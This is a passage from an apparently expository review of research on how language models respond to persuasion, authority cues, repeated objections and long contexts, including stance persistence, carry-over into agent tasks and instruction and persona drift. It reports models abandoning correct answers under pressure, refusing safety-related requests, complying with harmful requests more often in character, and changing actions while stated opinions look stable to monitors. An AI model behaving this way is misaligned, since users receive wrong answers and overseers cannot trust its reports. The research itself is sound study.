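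GPT-6 Sol's score of 0.7 for independence is misleading because it comes from a part of the test that also varied the sources' reliability. Reliability alone moved the model's choices by 94 points, which left almost no room for other variables to affect them. When the researchers varied independence while keeping the number of messages and messengers fixed, GPT-6 Sol's choices moved by 42 points. The same part of the test varied how clearly the current evidence identified the item in question. Clarity is the closest of these variables to argument quality, and it moved the commercial models' choices by only 5 to 12 points.

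"Event time" is the effect of making an observation more recent, which is sensible to consider when the question is about the current situation. "Text order" is the effect of putting a report first on the page, and a minus sign means the model favoured the report placed last. Order carries no information about the truth, yet Qwen3.5-27B strongly favoured the last report. InternVL3.5-14B, an open model not in the table, favoured the first report by 39 points.

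These biases had little effect when a trusted record settled the dispute. All eight models in the table then answered correctly in about 97 to 100 percent of cases. A benchmark of only questions with clear answers would therefore make these models look nearly identical.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to get three Qwen models to use information they could already recognise. Restating the relevant facts in prose raised the swap effect from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 4.6 to 13.6 points in Qwen3.6-27B. Arranging the same facts as a structured record made no reliable further difference. Adding a general rule for weighing evidence, without a hint about the answer, raised the effect to 64.4 and 65.0 points respectively. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect stayed below 1 point throughout, though the rule made the model more sensitive to independence.

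The weight that the two larger models give a source depends heavily on how the prompt presents the record and whether it tells them to use it. Even an irrelevant passage about as long as the structured record cut Qwen3.5-27B's text-order bias from 41.8 to 16.0 points.

### Authority, evidence and emotion

A title or group label gives a model less reason to trust a source than a track record does. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tested such labels on six models from 2024, using 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general facts, medicine and hate speech. Over four rounds, the models read messages that argued for the wrong answer through repetition, logic, credibility or emotion. Some versions added a feature of the source (authority or membership of the same group), the message (politeness or statistics) or the receiver (such as an instruction that gave the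 model low self-esteem). After each round, the researchers asked the question in a separate exchange that they left out of the conversation. Their robustness score is the percentage of questions on which the model had not switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

Authority had no consistent effect. On general facts, it lowered the robustness of Llama 3.3 70B from 45.3 to 31.6, as research on people would suggest, but raised that of Mistral 7B, a small open model, from 8.9 to 27.4. Statistics made GPT-4o mini easier to mislead on medical questions (robustness fell from 42.9 to 28.2) and Llama 3.2 3B harder to mislead on general facts (robustness rose from 4.3 to 19.0). All four additions to the source or the message raised Mistral 7B's score on general facts to between 22 and 27, so the change in wording may have mattered more than its meaning.

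Llama 3.2 3B, the weakest model, made 82.5 percent of its changes after the first message, which left few correct answers for later rounds to overturn. GPT-4o mini kept its correct answers much longer, especially on general facts and hate speech.

Huang and colleagues also asked the models to rate their confidence with each answer. Repeatedly stating an attitude can strengthen it in people, but asking the models for confidence lowered average robustness in 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set, although Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B often became more robust. Stated confidence usually fell over successive rounds before an answer changed. The rating may have brought out existing uncertainty, or the extra task may have interfered with the answer. Either way, asking a model to reflect does not reliably make it more resistant.

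There is little evidence on how emotional appeals affect models. The main comparisons in this study average the emotional appeals with the other three kinds, and a check of the messages showed that some of the emotional ones were off topic. Meincke and colleagues found that liking, which their prompts conveyed through praise, had one of the smallest effects of the seven principles they tested, but they warn against ranking the principles because the effects depended so much on wording.

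### Whose opinion it is

In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) varied the source of a position while giving almost no argument for it. They had eight models answer 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then asked again after planting a position the model had not chosen and attributing it to the model's own earlier answer, the user or another AI. GPT-4o came to favour the planted position over its original one in 91 percent of trials when the position was attributed to GPT-4o itself, 44 percent when it was attributed to the user and 17 percent when it was attributed to another AI. For the newer GPT-5.4, the figures were 13, 11 and 8 percent. In a follow-up on 20 dilemmas, most of the extra influence of a supposed earlier answer came from the word "your".

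GPT-5.4 resisted the same position much less when instructed to consider it, and came to favour it in 85 percent of trials. An experiment on authority therefore has to avoid wording that the model could treat as an order, or obedience will be mistaken for deference to expertise.

In a separate experiment, Wang and Koch reminded each model of its earlier answer and gave it an argument for another position. Memory-only control trials included just the reminder, to separate its effect from the argument's. GPT-5.4 moved 47 percent of the way towards positions on the other side of the scale that were no more than two steps from its own, but only 13 percent of the way towards those at least four steps away. Most of the other models showed a similar drop. Adjusting for the arguments' length, tone and rated persuasiveness changed the estimated effect of distance by at most 19 percent, so the drop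 probably wasn't just due to worse arguments for distant positions. On 17 factual questions, the researchers found no consistent effect of distance.

The number of simulated peers on each side also mattered. GPT-4o lost majority confidence in its initial answer in 3 percent of trials when one of three peers supported that answer, and in 43 percent when all three opposed it.

### What a cue is worth in money

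A cue can look powerful just because nothing competes with it, so Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) tested cues against price in *A Cue's Hidden Price*. They started with two products with matching prices, ratings and specifications, added a sentence to one description, and raised that product's price until the model recommended it only half the time. The premium at that point is the cue's price.

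For GPT-4o choosing headphones, a recommendation from audio experts was worth 19.8 percent of the product's price, and a claim that over 10,000 customers had bought it was worth 12.9 percent. A warning of low stock was worth 1.6 percent, about the same as a neutral factual sentence. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with the low-stock warning 95 percent of the time and the one with the popularity claim 100 percent of the time, so the choice rates barely reflected how much stronger the popularity claim was. The largest effect, 22.3 percent, came from giving the share of buyers who kept the product instead of the share who returned it, although both convey the same information.

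GPT-4o did consider whether the expertise was relevant. A recommendation from the same audio experts was worth a price premium of 1.9 percent on a coffee machine, compared with 21.6 percent for experts in the right field. On headphones, the premium for an expert recommendation ranged from 1.6 percent for Claude Sonnet to 19.8 percent for GPT-4o across six models. All six, including Claude Sonnet, chose the recommended product in at least 75 percent of trials at equal prices, but some gave it up at a smaller premium because they were more sensitive to price. Because each category had only six pairs of products, the order of the cues is more reliable than the exact percentages.

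### Which models discount a weak source

A sleeper effect can only begin with a discount, meaning that information about the source makes a message less persuasive than it would have been alone. The history-swap measure compares two sources, so it doesn't quite test for this. A model could score 100 by giving extra weight to the better source without discounting the worse one. A low score is easier to interpret, since a model that chooses the same way whichever source has the better record isn't discounting the worse one for its record.

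GPT-6 Sol, Kimi-K2.6 and Grok 4.3 are therefore the best candidates for a sleeper effect, and Claude Opus 4.7 is a weaker candidate. GPT-5.4 and the three 27B Qwen models are poor candidates under ordinary prompting, but two of the Qwen models became much better candidates when the prompt restated the records and supplied a rule.

Two of the other experiments make a comparison closer to the one needed. In their follow-up, Wang and Koch also presented the planted position as an earlier response without saying whose it was. GPT-5.4-mini came to favour the position in 23 percent of those trials, but in only 7.5 percent when it was attributed to another AI. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max showed no such drop.

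In the shopping study, GPT-4o treated audio experts' recommendation of a coffee machine much like a neutral sentence, so it neither helped nor hurt the machine's chances. Jev, a model that outputs choice probabilities instead of text, never chose the recommended machine in 144 trials at equal prices, though it would have done so about half the time if the recommendation had made no difference. However, an expert in an unrelated field isn't necessarily untrustworthy, and neither is another AI. A direct test of distrust would give a model the same message with no source, with a reliable source, and with a source it has specific reason to distrust.

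The Qwen results also suggest that a discount can depend on a few lines of the prompt. If those lines later drop out of the context but the claim stays, the discount could disappear without any new argument for the claim. Qwen3.8-27B showed no measurable discount of this kind, so if a weak source's influence on it grew over time, that growth would need another explanation.

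## Whether a changed stance survives later turns and alters later actions

Most experiments on first exposure end as soon as the model changes its answer. Jeong and colleagues asked for the model's stance again after eight unrelated exchanges. They also gave persuaded agents coding or web research tasks to see whether the agents worked differently.

The experiment used three small models: OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano, Mistral Nemo 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each trial used two opposed claims on a contested topic, such as whether universities should keep tenure as it is. The persuasive message was a single sentence of at most 28 words arguing for the claim the tested model hadn't chosen. A language model wrote it using one of five tactics. A logical appeal gave reasons, an evidence-based one cited measured results, and an authority endorsement cited experts or official standards. Urgency added time pressure,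 and anchoring opened with a large demand to make a smaller one look reasonable.

Each published percentage corresponds to a whole number of trials out of 196, so each combination of model and tactic had 196 trials, or 28 for each of the seven personas (short style instructions such as "polite and structured") that the agents used. Multiplying the percentages by 196 gives the counts, and from those the retention ratios, which Jeong and colleagues don't report. In the table, "136 of 177" means that the model changed its stance in 177 trials and still held the new one after the distractors in 136 of them.

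| Tactic | gpt-4.1-nano | Mistral Nemo 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 101 of 157 (0.64) | 64 of 75 (0.85) | 170 of 171 (0.99) |
| Logical appeal | 124 of 166 (0.75) | 83 of 90 (0.92) | 141 of 141 (1.00) |
| Evidence | 134 of 175 (0.77) | 90 of 96 (0.94) | 158 of 158 (1.00) |
| Authority | 136 of 177 (0.77) | 86 of 99 (0.87) | 147 of 148 (0.99) |
| Urgency | 130 of 178 (0.73) | 82 of 90 (0.91) | 129 of 129 (1.00) |
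| Anchoring | 128 of 176 (0.73) | 85 of 97 (0.88) | 133 of 134 (0.99) |

### Do arguments outlast an appeal to authority?

If models resembled the people in Petty and Cacioppo's theory, stance changes caused by evidence or logic would outlast those caused by authority, provided each tactic initially changed the same number of stances. In gpt-4.1-nano, evidence initially changed 175 stances and authority changed 177. Their retention ratios are the same to two decimal places, and the ratio for logic is slightly lower. The margin of error on the difference between evidence and authority is about 9 percentage points either way, so either could have a modest advantage, but probably not a large one.

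For Mistral Nemo, the share of changes that lasted was 0.94 for evidence, 0.92 for logic and 0.87 for authority, which is the predicted order. But the 7-point gap between evidence and authority is based on only 6 reversals against 13, and its margin of error is about 8 points. Evidence and logic combined had 13 reversals in 186 changes, compared with 13 in 99 for authority, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eleven. Reliably detecting a true difference of 7 points would require nearly 300 initial changes per tactic, or about three times as many trials. These margins are also optimistic, because they are calculated as if trials that share topics and personas were independent.

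One model therefore gives the prediction weak support and the other gives it none. The experiment also wasn't a demanding test of the theory, because 28 words contain little to think about, and without strong and weak versions of each argument nobody can tell whether the models responded to the reasons. In Mistral Nemo, the effect of urgency lasted about as well as that of logic, although time pressure is no reason to prefer one claim about tenure to another.

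### Changes that happened without persuasion

The no-tactic row is a bigger problem than the small samples. Subtracting it, as in the earlier worked example, gives an impossible "retention ratio" of 1.75 for gpt-4.1-nano, because authority produced 177 − 157 = 20 extra initial changes but 136 − 101 = 35 extra lasting ones. The subtraction assumes that persuasion adds some changes and leaves the others as they were, but here it apparently also preserved changes that would otherwise have reversed. All five tactics show the same pattern, so in this model the persuasive sentence seems to have done more to maintain a new stance than to cause it. Retention rose from 0.64 with no tactic to 0.77 with authority, a difference of about 12 points with a margin of error of about 10, so the rise is probably real.

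The results for Llama 3.1 8B can't show which kind of persuasion lasts. The model changed its stance in 171 of 196 trials with no tactic, and every tactic produced fewer changes than that. Its retention ratios are all at or near 1, too close together to rank the tactics. In the no-tactic trials, its second and third answers nearly always agreed, and the first was the one that differed. The model seems to give one answer at the start and a different, stable one whenever it is asked again, rather than being persuaded and then retaining the new stance.

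The cause is unclear. In their agent experiments, Jeong and colleagues followed both the persuasive sentence and its neutral counterpart with a "commitment loop", further steps to get the agent to commit to a position. If the no-tactic trials also had this loop, it may have caused much of the persuasion.

Larger models don't normally change their answers this often without pressure. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, had nine leading models judge, for example, whether a text was toxic or written by an AI. Their verdicts changed only 2 to 9 percent of the time when the researchers repeated the question, added random characters to the prompt or swapped the order of two arguments. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11 percent of answers. Contested opinions are probably less stable than these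 judgements, since *Jagged Judges* also found that verdicts were easiest to shift on items where the nine models initially disagreed. Still, rates of 80 and 87 percent with no tactic suggest a problem with the procedure or the models, and they make it risky to apply the retention ratios to larger models.

### Less fading after more distractors

Jeong and colleagues also tested gpt-4.1-nano with one distractor instead of eight. More changes survived the longer delay, the opposite of what we would expect if unrelated text gradually weakened the new stance. For the six personas with published results at both lengths, the retention ratio rose from 0.66 with one distractor to 0.79 with eight for authority, from 0.63 to 0.77 for evidence, from 0.54 to 0.77 for logic, and from 0.34 to 0.65 with no tactic.

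My best guess is that some of the apparent fading comes from asking the same question again too soon, though the experiment doesn't settle this. A repeated question can act as a mild challenge to the last answer, much as "Are you sure?" does, and eight unrelated exchanges in between may weaken that effect.

Authority's lead over logic also shrank from 12 points after one distractor to 2 after eight. If the human theory applies to models, argument-based changes should gain on cue-based ones in this way, but a shift of this size could easily be chance.

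Repeated measurement is also a problem because the model's second answer stays in the transcript and can influence the third. Huang and Zhang's planted answers influenced later answers in the same way. Researchers could avoid this by copying the conversation just after the persuasive sentence, then asking for the stance immediately in one copy and only after the distractors in the other. That would measure how many stances differ at each point, but it wouldn't show which individual changes had reversed.

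### Carry-over to unrelated work

In the second half of the study, the coding agent wrote and ran Python until its program passed all the tests, and the research agent visited at least five websites and wrote a report. Neither task was related to the claims. Jeong and colleagues use the term "persuasion propagation" for an effect of earlier persuasion on unrelated tasks like these.

The study compared agents that had changed their stance with agents that had faced the same tactic and kept theirs. It used two coding scores and three web-research scores for each of three models, and none of the 15 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. The agents weren't randomly assigned to change their stance, so those that did may have differed from the others in some other way.

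The study's headline figures appear much stronger. It reports that persuasion increased time spent on web research by 56 percent and the number of domains visited by 16.3 percent, relative to a baseline. The method section defines the baseline for persuasion as a neutral conversation, after which agents took 61 seconds and visited 2.15 domains. If the headline figures use the same baseline, persuaded agents took about 95 seconds and visited 2.5 domains. Agents with no prior conversation took 83 seconds and visited 2.47 domains. About two thirds of the extra time and nearly all of the extra domains would then come from the neutral conversation making agents do less, which nobody has explained.

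Jeong and colleagues suggest that persuasion has real effects that differ between personas and cancel out in the average. With gpt-4.1-nano, for example, persuaded agents scored lower on depth of research under one persona and higher under another. But small groups also differ by chance. Repeated runs of the same task agreed on the direction of the change about 72 to 79 percent of the time, but there may have been few repeats. With three repeats, agreement would average 75 percent even if both directions were equally likely.

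The lack of a link between how easily a model changes its stance and how much its behaviour shifts later is also weak evidence. Llama 3.1 8B changed its stance in about two thirds to four fifths of persuasion trials and Mistral Nemo in about half. Neither showed a clear average difference in behaviour, so there was little behavioural effect for susceptibility to predict.

### A stance written into the prompt

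The clearest effect on behaviour came when Jeong and colleagues assigned the agent a belief instead of trying to persuade it. Before a web-research task, they added a paragraph to the prompt telling the agent that it believed a certain claim and should act accordingly. Other versions told it that it disbelieved the claim or had formed no view.

Agents with the belief averaged 3.2 searches, compared with 4.4 for those with the disbelief (p = 0.004), and visited 4.4 different pages instead of 5.2. The disbelieving agents behaved almost exactly like the neutral ones. Jeong and colleagues interpret this as a sign that a belief affects behaviour more when it is in the agent's starting context than when someone persuades the agent of it.

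Alternatively, the agents may have been following an instruction, since the paragraph told them to let the belief affect their judgement. The disbelief version contained a matching instruction but had almost no effect, which counts against the simplest form of that explanation. This difference between the versions also makes the result harder to understand, because the claims came in opposed pairs, so disbelieving one is close to believing the other. Neither gives an agent any reason to search the web less.

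The neutral text also changed how much agents searched. Agents told they had no view on an irrelevant claim averaged 4.3 searches, compared with 2.5 for agents given no such text in a slightly different setup. That difference is larger than the one the belief produced. An experimenter who compared the belief only with an empty prompt would have concluded that the belief made agents search more.

### Actions that express the stance

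An opinion about tenure has no obvious consequence for web searches, so these experiments can't show whether argument-based changes guide behaviour better than cue-based ones. Geng and colleagues came closer to testing this by using tasks in which each available action implied a position on the question discussed.

Models from different developers discussed 30 requests that raised safety concerns and 30 moral dilemmas. In a debate, each model defended one side without an assigned technique. In the persuasion condition, one model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's stance with one of five assigned techniques: information, social norms, values, empathy, or "elite cues" (the support of high-status members of a group). GPT-5's stated positions shifted 54.7 percent of the time after a debate and 72.7 percent of the time after persuasion with information. With the other four techniques,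 they shifted between 60.8 and 65.7 percent of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet's positions shifted far less often, 27.2 percent of the time with information and 15.1 percent with elite cues, partly because it often refused the safety-related requests and ended up persuading the other model that they were harmful.

Information was therefore more effective than elite cues at changing what both models said, as it might be with an attentive audience, but this advantage didn't extend to what they did. GPT-5's actions shifted 43.3 percent of the time after information and 41.1 percent after elite cues, while Claude's shifted 37.8 and 43.9 percent. Across all the techniques, the choice of technique had no detectable effect on actions. This goes against the prediction from human research, though not decisively, because the statistical test covered only two models and could have missed a small effect. The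 percentages also include any answers or actions that would have changed without an argument.

Geng and colleagues then varied the length of the conversation from two rounds to ten, using information and empathy. Stated positions changed early and then levelled off, but actions kept changing as the conversation went on. A developer who monitored an agent only by asking for its opinion might conclude after a few rounds that the conversation had stopped influencing it, even though its choice of tools was still changing.

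Because Geng and colleagues didn't measure again after a delay, nobody knows how many of these shifts would have survived even one unrelated exchange.

### Change from reading

Models can also change their stated positions without anyone arguing against them. Geng and colleagues asked six models 51 survey questions, on subjects such as gun control and single-use plastics, before and after the models read political and historical texts, up to 80,000 words at a time. Grok 4 changed 27.2 percent of its answers, Claude 4 Sonnet 18.4 percent and GPT-5 13.5 percent. The models generally moved towards the politics of the text. Conservative texts had more effect, probably because most of the models' initial answers were progressive, which left more room to move in the conservative direction.

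When the models searched for their own material, their stated positions shifted less (10.8 percent for Grok 4 and 1.7 percent for GPT-5). Geng and colleagues note that the research agent collected short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books. GPT-5's actions still changed in 9.9 percent of cases after research, but because its stated positions shifted so little, some of those changes could be ordinary variation in which tool it picks.

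With two conservative books, the shifts generally grew as the models read more, from 5,000 tokens up to 80,000. With two progressive books, shifts appeared early or not at all, and further reading rarely changed that.

The researchers tested which passages were responsible by blanking out the sentences most closely related to each survey question. On a smaller set of questions, Grok 4 had changed 90 percent of its answers after reading the original conservative texts, and it still changed 90 percent with the 200 most relevant sentences missing. Geng and colleagues infer that the general framing of a text causes the shift, not its specific information. However, the ten most relevant sentences on their own changed 76.7 percent of Grok 4's answers, and the top 50 changed 90 percent, so it seems that either the framing or the relevant sentences can be enough. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed too few of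 its answers on the same questions to help decide between the two readings.

This result makes it hard to sort influences neatly into arguments and cues, because a long book contains many of both. Blanking out the passages that argue about gun control still leaves hundreds of pages that make one political outlook seem normal.

### Answers given under continued pressure

SycEval, a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues, found that a model that has given in to a user's claim often stays agreeable in later turns, according to *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026).

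How long a wrong answer lasts seems to depend on what the user said to produce it. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) took medical questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly and repeated the same objection for ten rounds. Any wrong answer at the end therefore shows a change that had lasted or come back. Dividing the share of answers that were wrong after round ten by the share that ever changed gives a rough counterpart to the retention ratio.

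| Repeated objection | Changed at least once | Wrong after round ten | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement alone | 22.7% | 13.4% | 0.59 |
| A physician disagrees | 9.7% | 6.9% | 0.71 |
| A senior physician disagrees | 8.3% | 6.0% | 0.72 |
| Other physicians agree with the user | 15.7% | 13.9% | 0.88 |
| The user names a wrong answer | 16.0% | 15.9% | 0.99 |

Disagreement alone changed the most answers, but those answers switched about four times each on average, often returning to the original. When the user named a particular wrong answer, GPT-4o changed its answer less often, but when it did, it almost always switched once and kept the new answer. Naming an answer gives the model a specific alternative to adopt. After the first switch, the transcript also contains the model's own statement of that answer, and the next round's objection supports it.

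The objection came back in every round, so the last column measures how stable an answer is while the pressure continues, not whether a change survives a delay with no new argument. It also doesn't compare arguments with cues, because none of these objections contained any medical reasoning. In a separate single-exchange test, Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave up 31.2 percent of its correct answers when the objection included a fabricated clinical explanation, but only 3.8 percent when it included the speaker's professional status instead. They didn't follow those changes over later turns. Running both versions through eight distractor turns would test the human theory far better than the 28-word sentences do, because the explanation gives the model something to evaluate.

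Asking again does not reliably undo such errors. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that models often abandon correct answers after a challenge that offers no alternative, but that neither challenges nor repeated questions correct wrong answers. If this holds generally, wrong answers can accumulate over a long conversation even when the user challenges right and wrong answers equally.

### What stronger models do over ten turns

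The distractor experiment covered only small models, but *Jagged Judges* tracked much stronger ones, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, through ten turns of objections. The researchers chose difficult, borderline cases, which made the models somewhat more likely to change their verdicts. When the user repeated an expression of doubt, a counterargument or an appeal to expert authority, the models kept about 80 percent of their verdicts, and nearly all of the effect came within the first two turns. A false claim that three independent reviewers disagreed had a larger immediate effect, with the models keeping about 73 percent of their verdicts after one turn. That effect levelled off around the fourth turn.

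A second model that adapted its arguments to the conversation changed no more verdicts than the mild objections at first, but only about half of the verdicts survived ten turns. Repeating an objection soon stops changing verdicts, while new arguments continue to change them. This resembles the central route in that content matters, but it isn't evidence of good judgement. Among verdicts with known labels, 70 percent of the changes under adaptive pressure were away from the right answer.

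How often a model changed its verdicts without pressure was a poor guide to how often it changed them under pressure. Claude 4.6 Opus changed the fewest verdicts when the researchers only repeated or rearranged the question (about 2 percent), but it changed 44 percent under sustained pressure. A low rate of spontaneous change still makes an experiment easier to interpret.

The answer format also affects when a change becomes visible. In the first turn of mild doubt, models that chose between two verdicts changed 14 percent of them, while models that used a five-point scale made a large move in only 0.5 percent of cases. After ten turns, the figures were 26.7 and 12.3 percent. On the scale, a verdict could drift one point at a time before it counted as changed. Jeong and colleagues used a two-way choice, which can't show such drift in either direction, so a stance that weakened during the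 distractor turns without crossing the midpoint would count as fully persistent.

### Locating the turn when persuasion happens

All of these measures rely on the model's answers, which can change while its internal information about the question stays much the same. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) cites several studies in which the correct answer often remained detectable in a model's intermediate activity while the model gave in to the user. A stance that fades after a few turns may therefore be one the model expressed only while under pressure. Stance questions can't distinguish that case from a real change that later reversed, so some researchers have turned to probes of the model's internal activity.

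In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained a probe to estimate, turn by turn, whether persuasion was succeeding in a conversation. GPT-4o wrote the training data, roughly 100 successful and 100 unsuccessful conversations. They trained the probe on the internal activity of Llama 3.2 3B, near its final layers, as it processed these conversations, and then applied it to conversations from two other collections.

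In one dataset, people tried to persuade each other to donate to charity in conversations of about 20 turns. The probe was best at separating successful from failed persuasion around the middle of these conversations, after the small talk and before the goodbyes. Conversations between GPT-based agents usually ran for ten turns and went straight to the argument. There the probe did best in the last turn or two, and it separated successes from failures perfectly at the second-to-last turn.

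In individual conversations, the probe's estimate fell sharply when someone refused to donate, but it rose at the end of a failed attempt because the two people parted on friendly terms. The probe was evidently responding to agreeable language as well as persuasion. In a test of persistence, polite distractor turns could therefore raise the estimate even if what the model says about the topic doesn't change.

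Llama 3.2 3B also read these conversations without taking part in them, so the probe shows where a transcript contains signs of persuasion, not when the persuaded party's internal state changed. If the persuaded party is a language model, researchers could examine that state directly by training a probe on that model and applying it before the persuasive message, just after it, and again after the distractor turns. Jaipersaud and colleagues' method could help researchers measure the delay from the turn where the stance changed rather than from the end of the conversation.

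## What weakens as a context grows

Text can lose influence over a model while it is still in the context. Jeong and colleagues found that eight unrelated exchanges did little to undo a new stance, but instructions at the start of a conversation often weaken as it goes on, and so can the manner that a developer has trained into a model. Added text could cause this weakening by diluting the model's attention, by being more recent, or by pointing to different behaviour. If dilution is the cause, meaningless text should weaken an instruction as much as meaningful text of the same length. The content of the added text should matter far more than its length if it weakens the instruction by pointing to different behaviour.

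### Dilution, recency and competition

Language models use attention to draw on earlier text. For each new token, each attention head (one of many versions of the calculation that run in parallel) gives a weight to every token already in the context, and these weights add up to 1. If the weights were all equal, a 200-token instruction would receive 20 percent of the total in a context of 1,000 tokens and 1 percent in a context of 20,000. In practice the weights are far from equal, and a model can keep a high weight on a few important tokens, so an instruction's share can shrink as the context grows but doesn't have to.

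Some models also favour recent text. In Zhang, Jiang and Lu's scenarios, Qwen3.5-27B favoured the last report. Each new message moves an opening instruction further from the end of the context.

How much added text competes with an earlier instruction depends on what the text contains. If a developer tells a model to answer in French, but the user writes in English and the model replies in English once, the transcript contains one instruction to use French and one example of ignoring it. Each further English reply adds another example, which may make the next English reply more likely.

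### How repeated examples add up

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, give a formula for how such examples accumulate. They treat the context as evidence about whether the model should continue a pattern of behaviour or its opposite. The odds of the pattern are its probability divided by the probability of the opposite, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. After N examples of the pattern,

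log-odds = b + γN^(1−α).

Here b is the log-odds before any examples, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α, between 0 and 1, makes each example add less than the one before. With the invented values b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log-odds after N examples are √N − 4.

| Examples (N) | Log-odds | Probability of the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% |
| 9 | −1 | 27% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% |
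| 25 | 1 | 73% |
| 36 | 2 | 88% |
| 64 | 4 | 98% |

The log-odds rise linearly with √N, but the probability hardly moves at first, rises quickly around the sixteenth example and then flattens out. It crosses 50% at N = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)), which is 4² = 16 here. A model with a stronger bias against the pattern needs more examples, such as 36 when b = −6.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They filled the context with up to 128 yes-or-no questions, each answered as a certain personality would, and measured how likely the model was to answer a new question as that personality would. They also pushed the model's internal activity towards or away from the personality, which acted like a change in b. At push strengths they had not used to fit the formula, its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the measured probabilities. These were averages over 100 sets of examples,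 so a single conversation may follow the formula less closely. The larger Llama 3.1 70B needed only a few examples.

All the examples in these tests pointed the same way, but the derivation also covers mixed evidence. With n examples of the pattern and k of its opposite, the second term becomes γ(n − k)/(n + k)^α. In the invented model, 16 examples bring the probability to 50 percent. Adding 9 contrary ones changes the log-odds to −4 + 7/5 = −2.6, which lowers the probability to 7 percent.

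In this account, an influence weakens mainly because contrary evidence cancels it, and the order of the examples makes no difference. The trained inclination b stays the same throughout, so the model returns to it when the evidence is evenly balanced.

### Instruction drift in 2024

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known early evidence that instructions weaken. They had two copies of Llama 2 Chat 70B talk to each other under different instructions, such as always replying in French or always sounding joyful. At each round they swapped the latest message for a test question, and a short program scored the answer for compliance. Across 200 conversations, compliance declined clearly within eight rounds. The tested model also began to follow the other copy's instruction, which it could only have picked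 up from that copy's messages.

Li and colleagues looked for a cause by tracking how much attention one head of the smaller Llama 2 7B gave to the opening instruction. The share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. If the growing context had simply diluted attention, the share would have fallen smoothly with every token, whoever wrote it. Li and colleagues suggest that a model's own words stay close to the instruction in its internal representation, while another speaker's words add something new.

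They presented this "attention decay" as a hypothesis because they had only seen two declines happen together, and in different models. As a partial test, they raised the instruction's share of attention while the model was running. Their method replaces a share π with π^k, so k = 0.5 turns 4 percent into 20 percent. Compliance improved, but accuracy on a general knowledge test fell somewhat. The improvement doesn't establish that attention decay caused the drift, since extra attention to an instruction might raise compliance even if the drift had another cause. Repeating the instruction before the user's messages worked better in later rounds.

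### Whether drift keeps growing

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue that drift levels off. Over conversations of eight to ten turns, they measured the difference D between a model's word probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, their standard for sticking to the original goal. D fluctuated around a steady level. They describe its average change per turn as p − qD, which is zero at D = p/q. For Llama 3.1 8B, the steady level was 20.4, and it fell to 17.6 when they restated the user's goal at two points. Drift sometimes resumed after the reminder.

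This is weaker evidence of a restoring force than it seems, because random variation around any fixed average gives the same pattern. Much of the difference was presumably there from the first turn, since a small Llama and GPT-4.1 are different models. The conversations were also short, at ten turns.

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) did find a decline in a far longer test, in which seven models played fictional characters, such as the computer HAL 9000, for over 100 rounds. Some dialogues were interviews with the character, and others were ordinary tasks such as planning a trip or writing a recipe. The models portrayed their characters less faithfully as the dialogues went on, and their answers in a personality interview became more like the ones they gave with no character assigned. Every dialogue fitted within the model's context window, so the character's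 description was still in the context.

The decline was steeper in the task dialogues, which is hard to explain by dilution unless those dialogues contained much more text. In an interview, nearly every answer is another example of the character. A request for a shortbread recipe gives the model little chance to sound like HAL, and a plain recipe is an example of the model's ordinary manner. Competition between the two kinds of example doesn't explain everything, though, because answers to questions about the character's background and expertise got worse at similar rates in both settings.

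Losing an assigned character isn't always bad. At first, the models complied with harmful requests more often in character than out of character, but this difference shrank as the dialogues went on.

### Drift in real coding sessions

All of these conversations were artificial. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 real sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI, donated by 29 volunteers. The longest had 2,484 user turns. The study tested whether the cautious, impersonal manner of a trained assistant survives this kind of work. A model that often says in a fresh chat that it has no favourite programming language may answer "Python" after hours of coding.

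The snapshot-then-probe method copies the transcript at some point, adds one unrelated question to the copy, records the answer and throws the copy away, so the question can't affect the session or any later measurement. The main set has five questions about the model as a programmer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rates each answer from 0 (a personal claim with no hedging) to 3 (fully assistant-like).

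Each measurement has a control in which meaningless filler, with the same number of characters and the same pattern of turns, replaces the session. The result is a drift gap:

drift gap = average rating after filler − average rating after the real session.

A positive gap means the content of the session weakened the assistant manner beyond any effect of its length. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after a real session, a gap of 0.83.

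Ding and colleagues gave the same long session to 23 models and measured nearly all of them at 12 points along it. The gap was at least 0.30 in 17 of the 23. GPT-5's gap was 0.28, Llama 3.3 70B showed no drift, and Cohere's small Command R7B became slightly more assistant-like. Neither the developer nor the use of written reasoning predicted the size of the gap. Claude Opus 4.1 also appeared not to drift, but it scored only 0.88 after filler, so it had little of the assistant-like manner to lose. Because Claude had written the agent's side of the session, other companies' models may have drifted partly by imitating Claude's style.

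The change was also narrow. On factual questions such as 7 times 8, the gap was exactly zero in 21 of 22 models, and answers to questions such as "Who are you?" drifted little. But when told to output one command with no introduction, Anthropic's older models broke the format more often after a real session than after filler, and usually wrote several times as much text.

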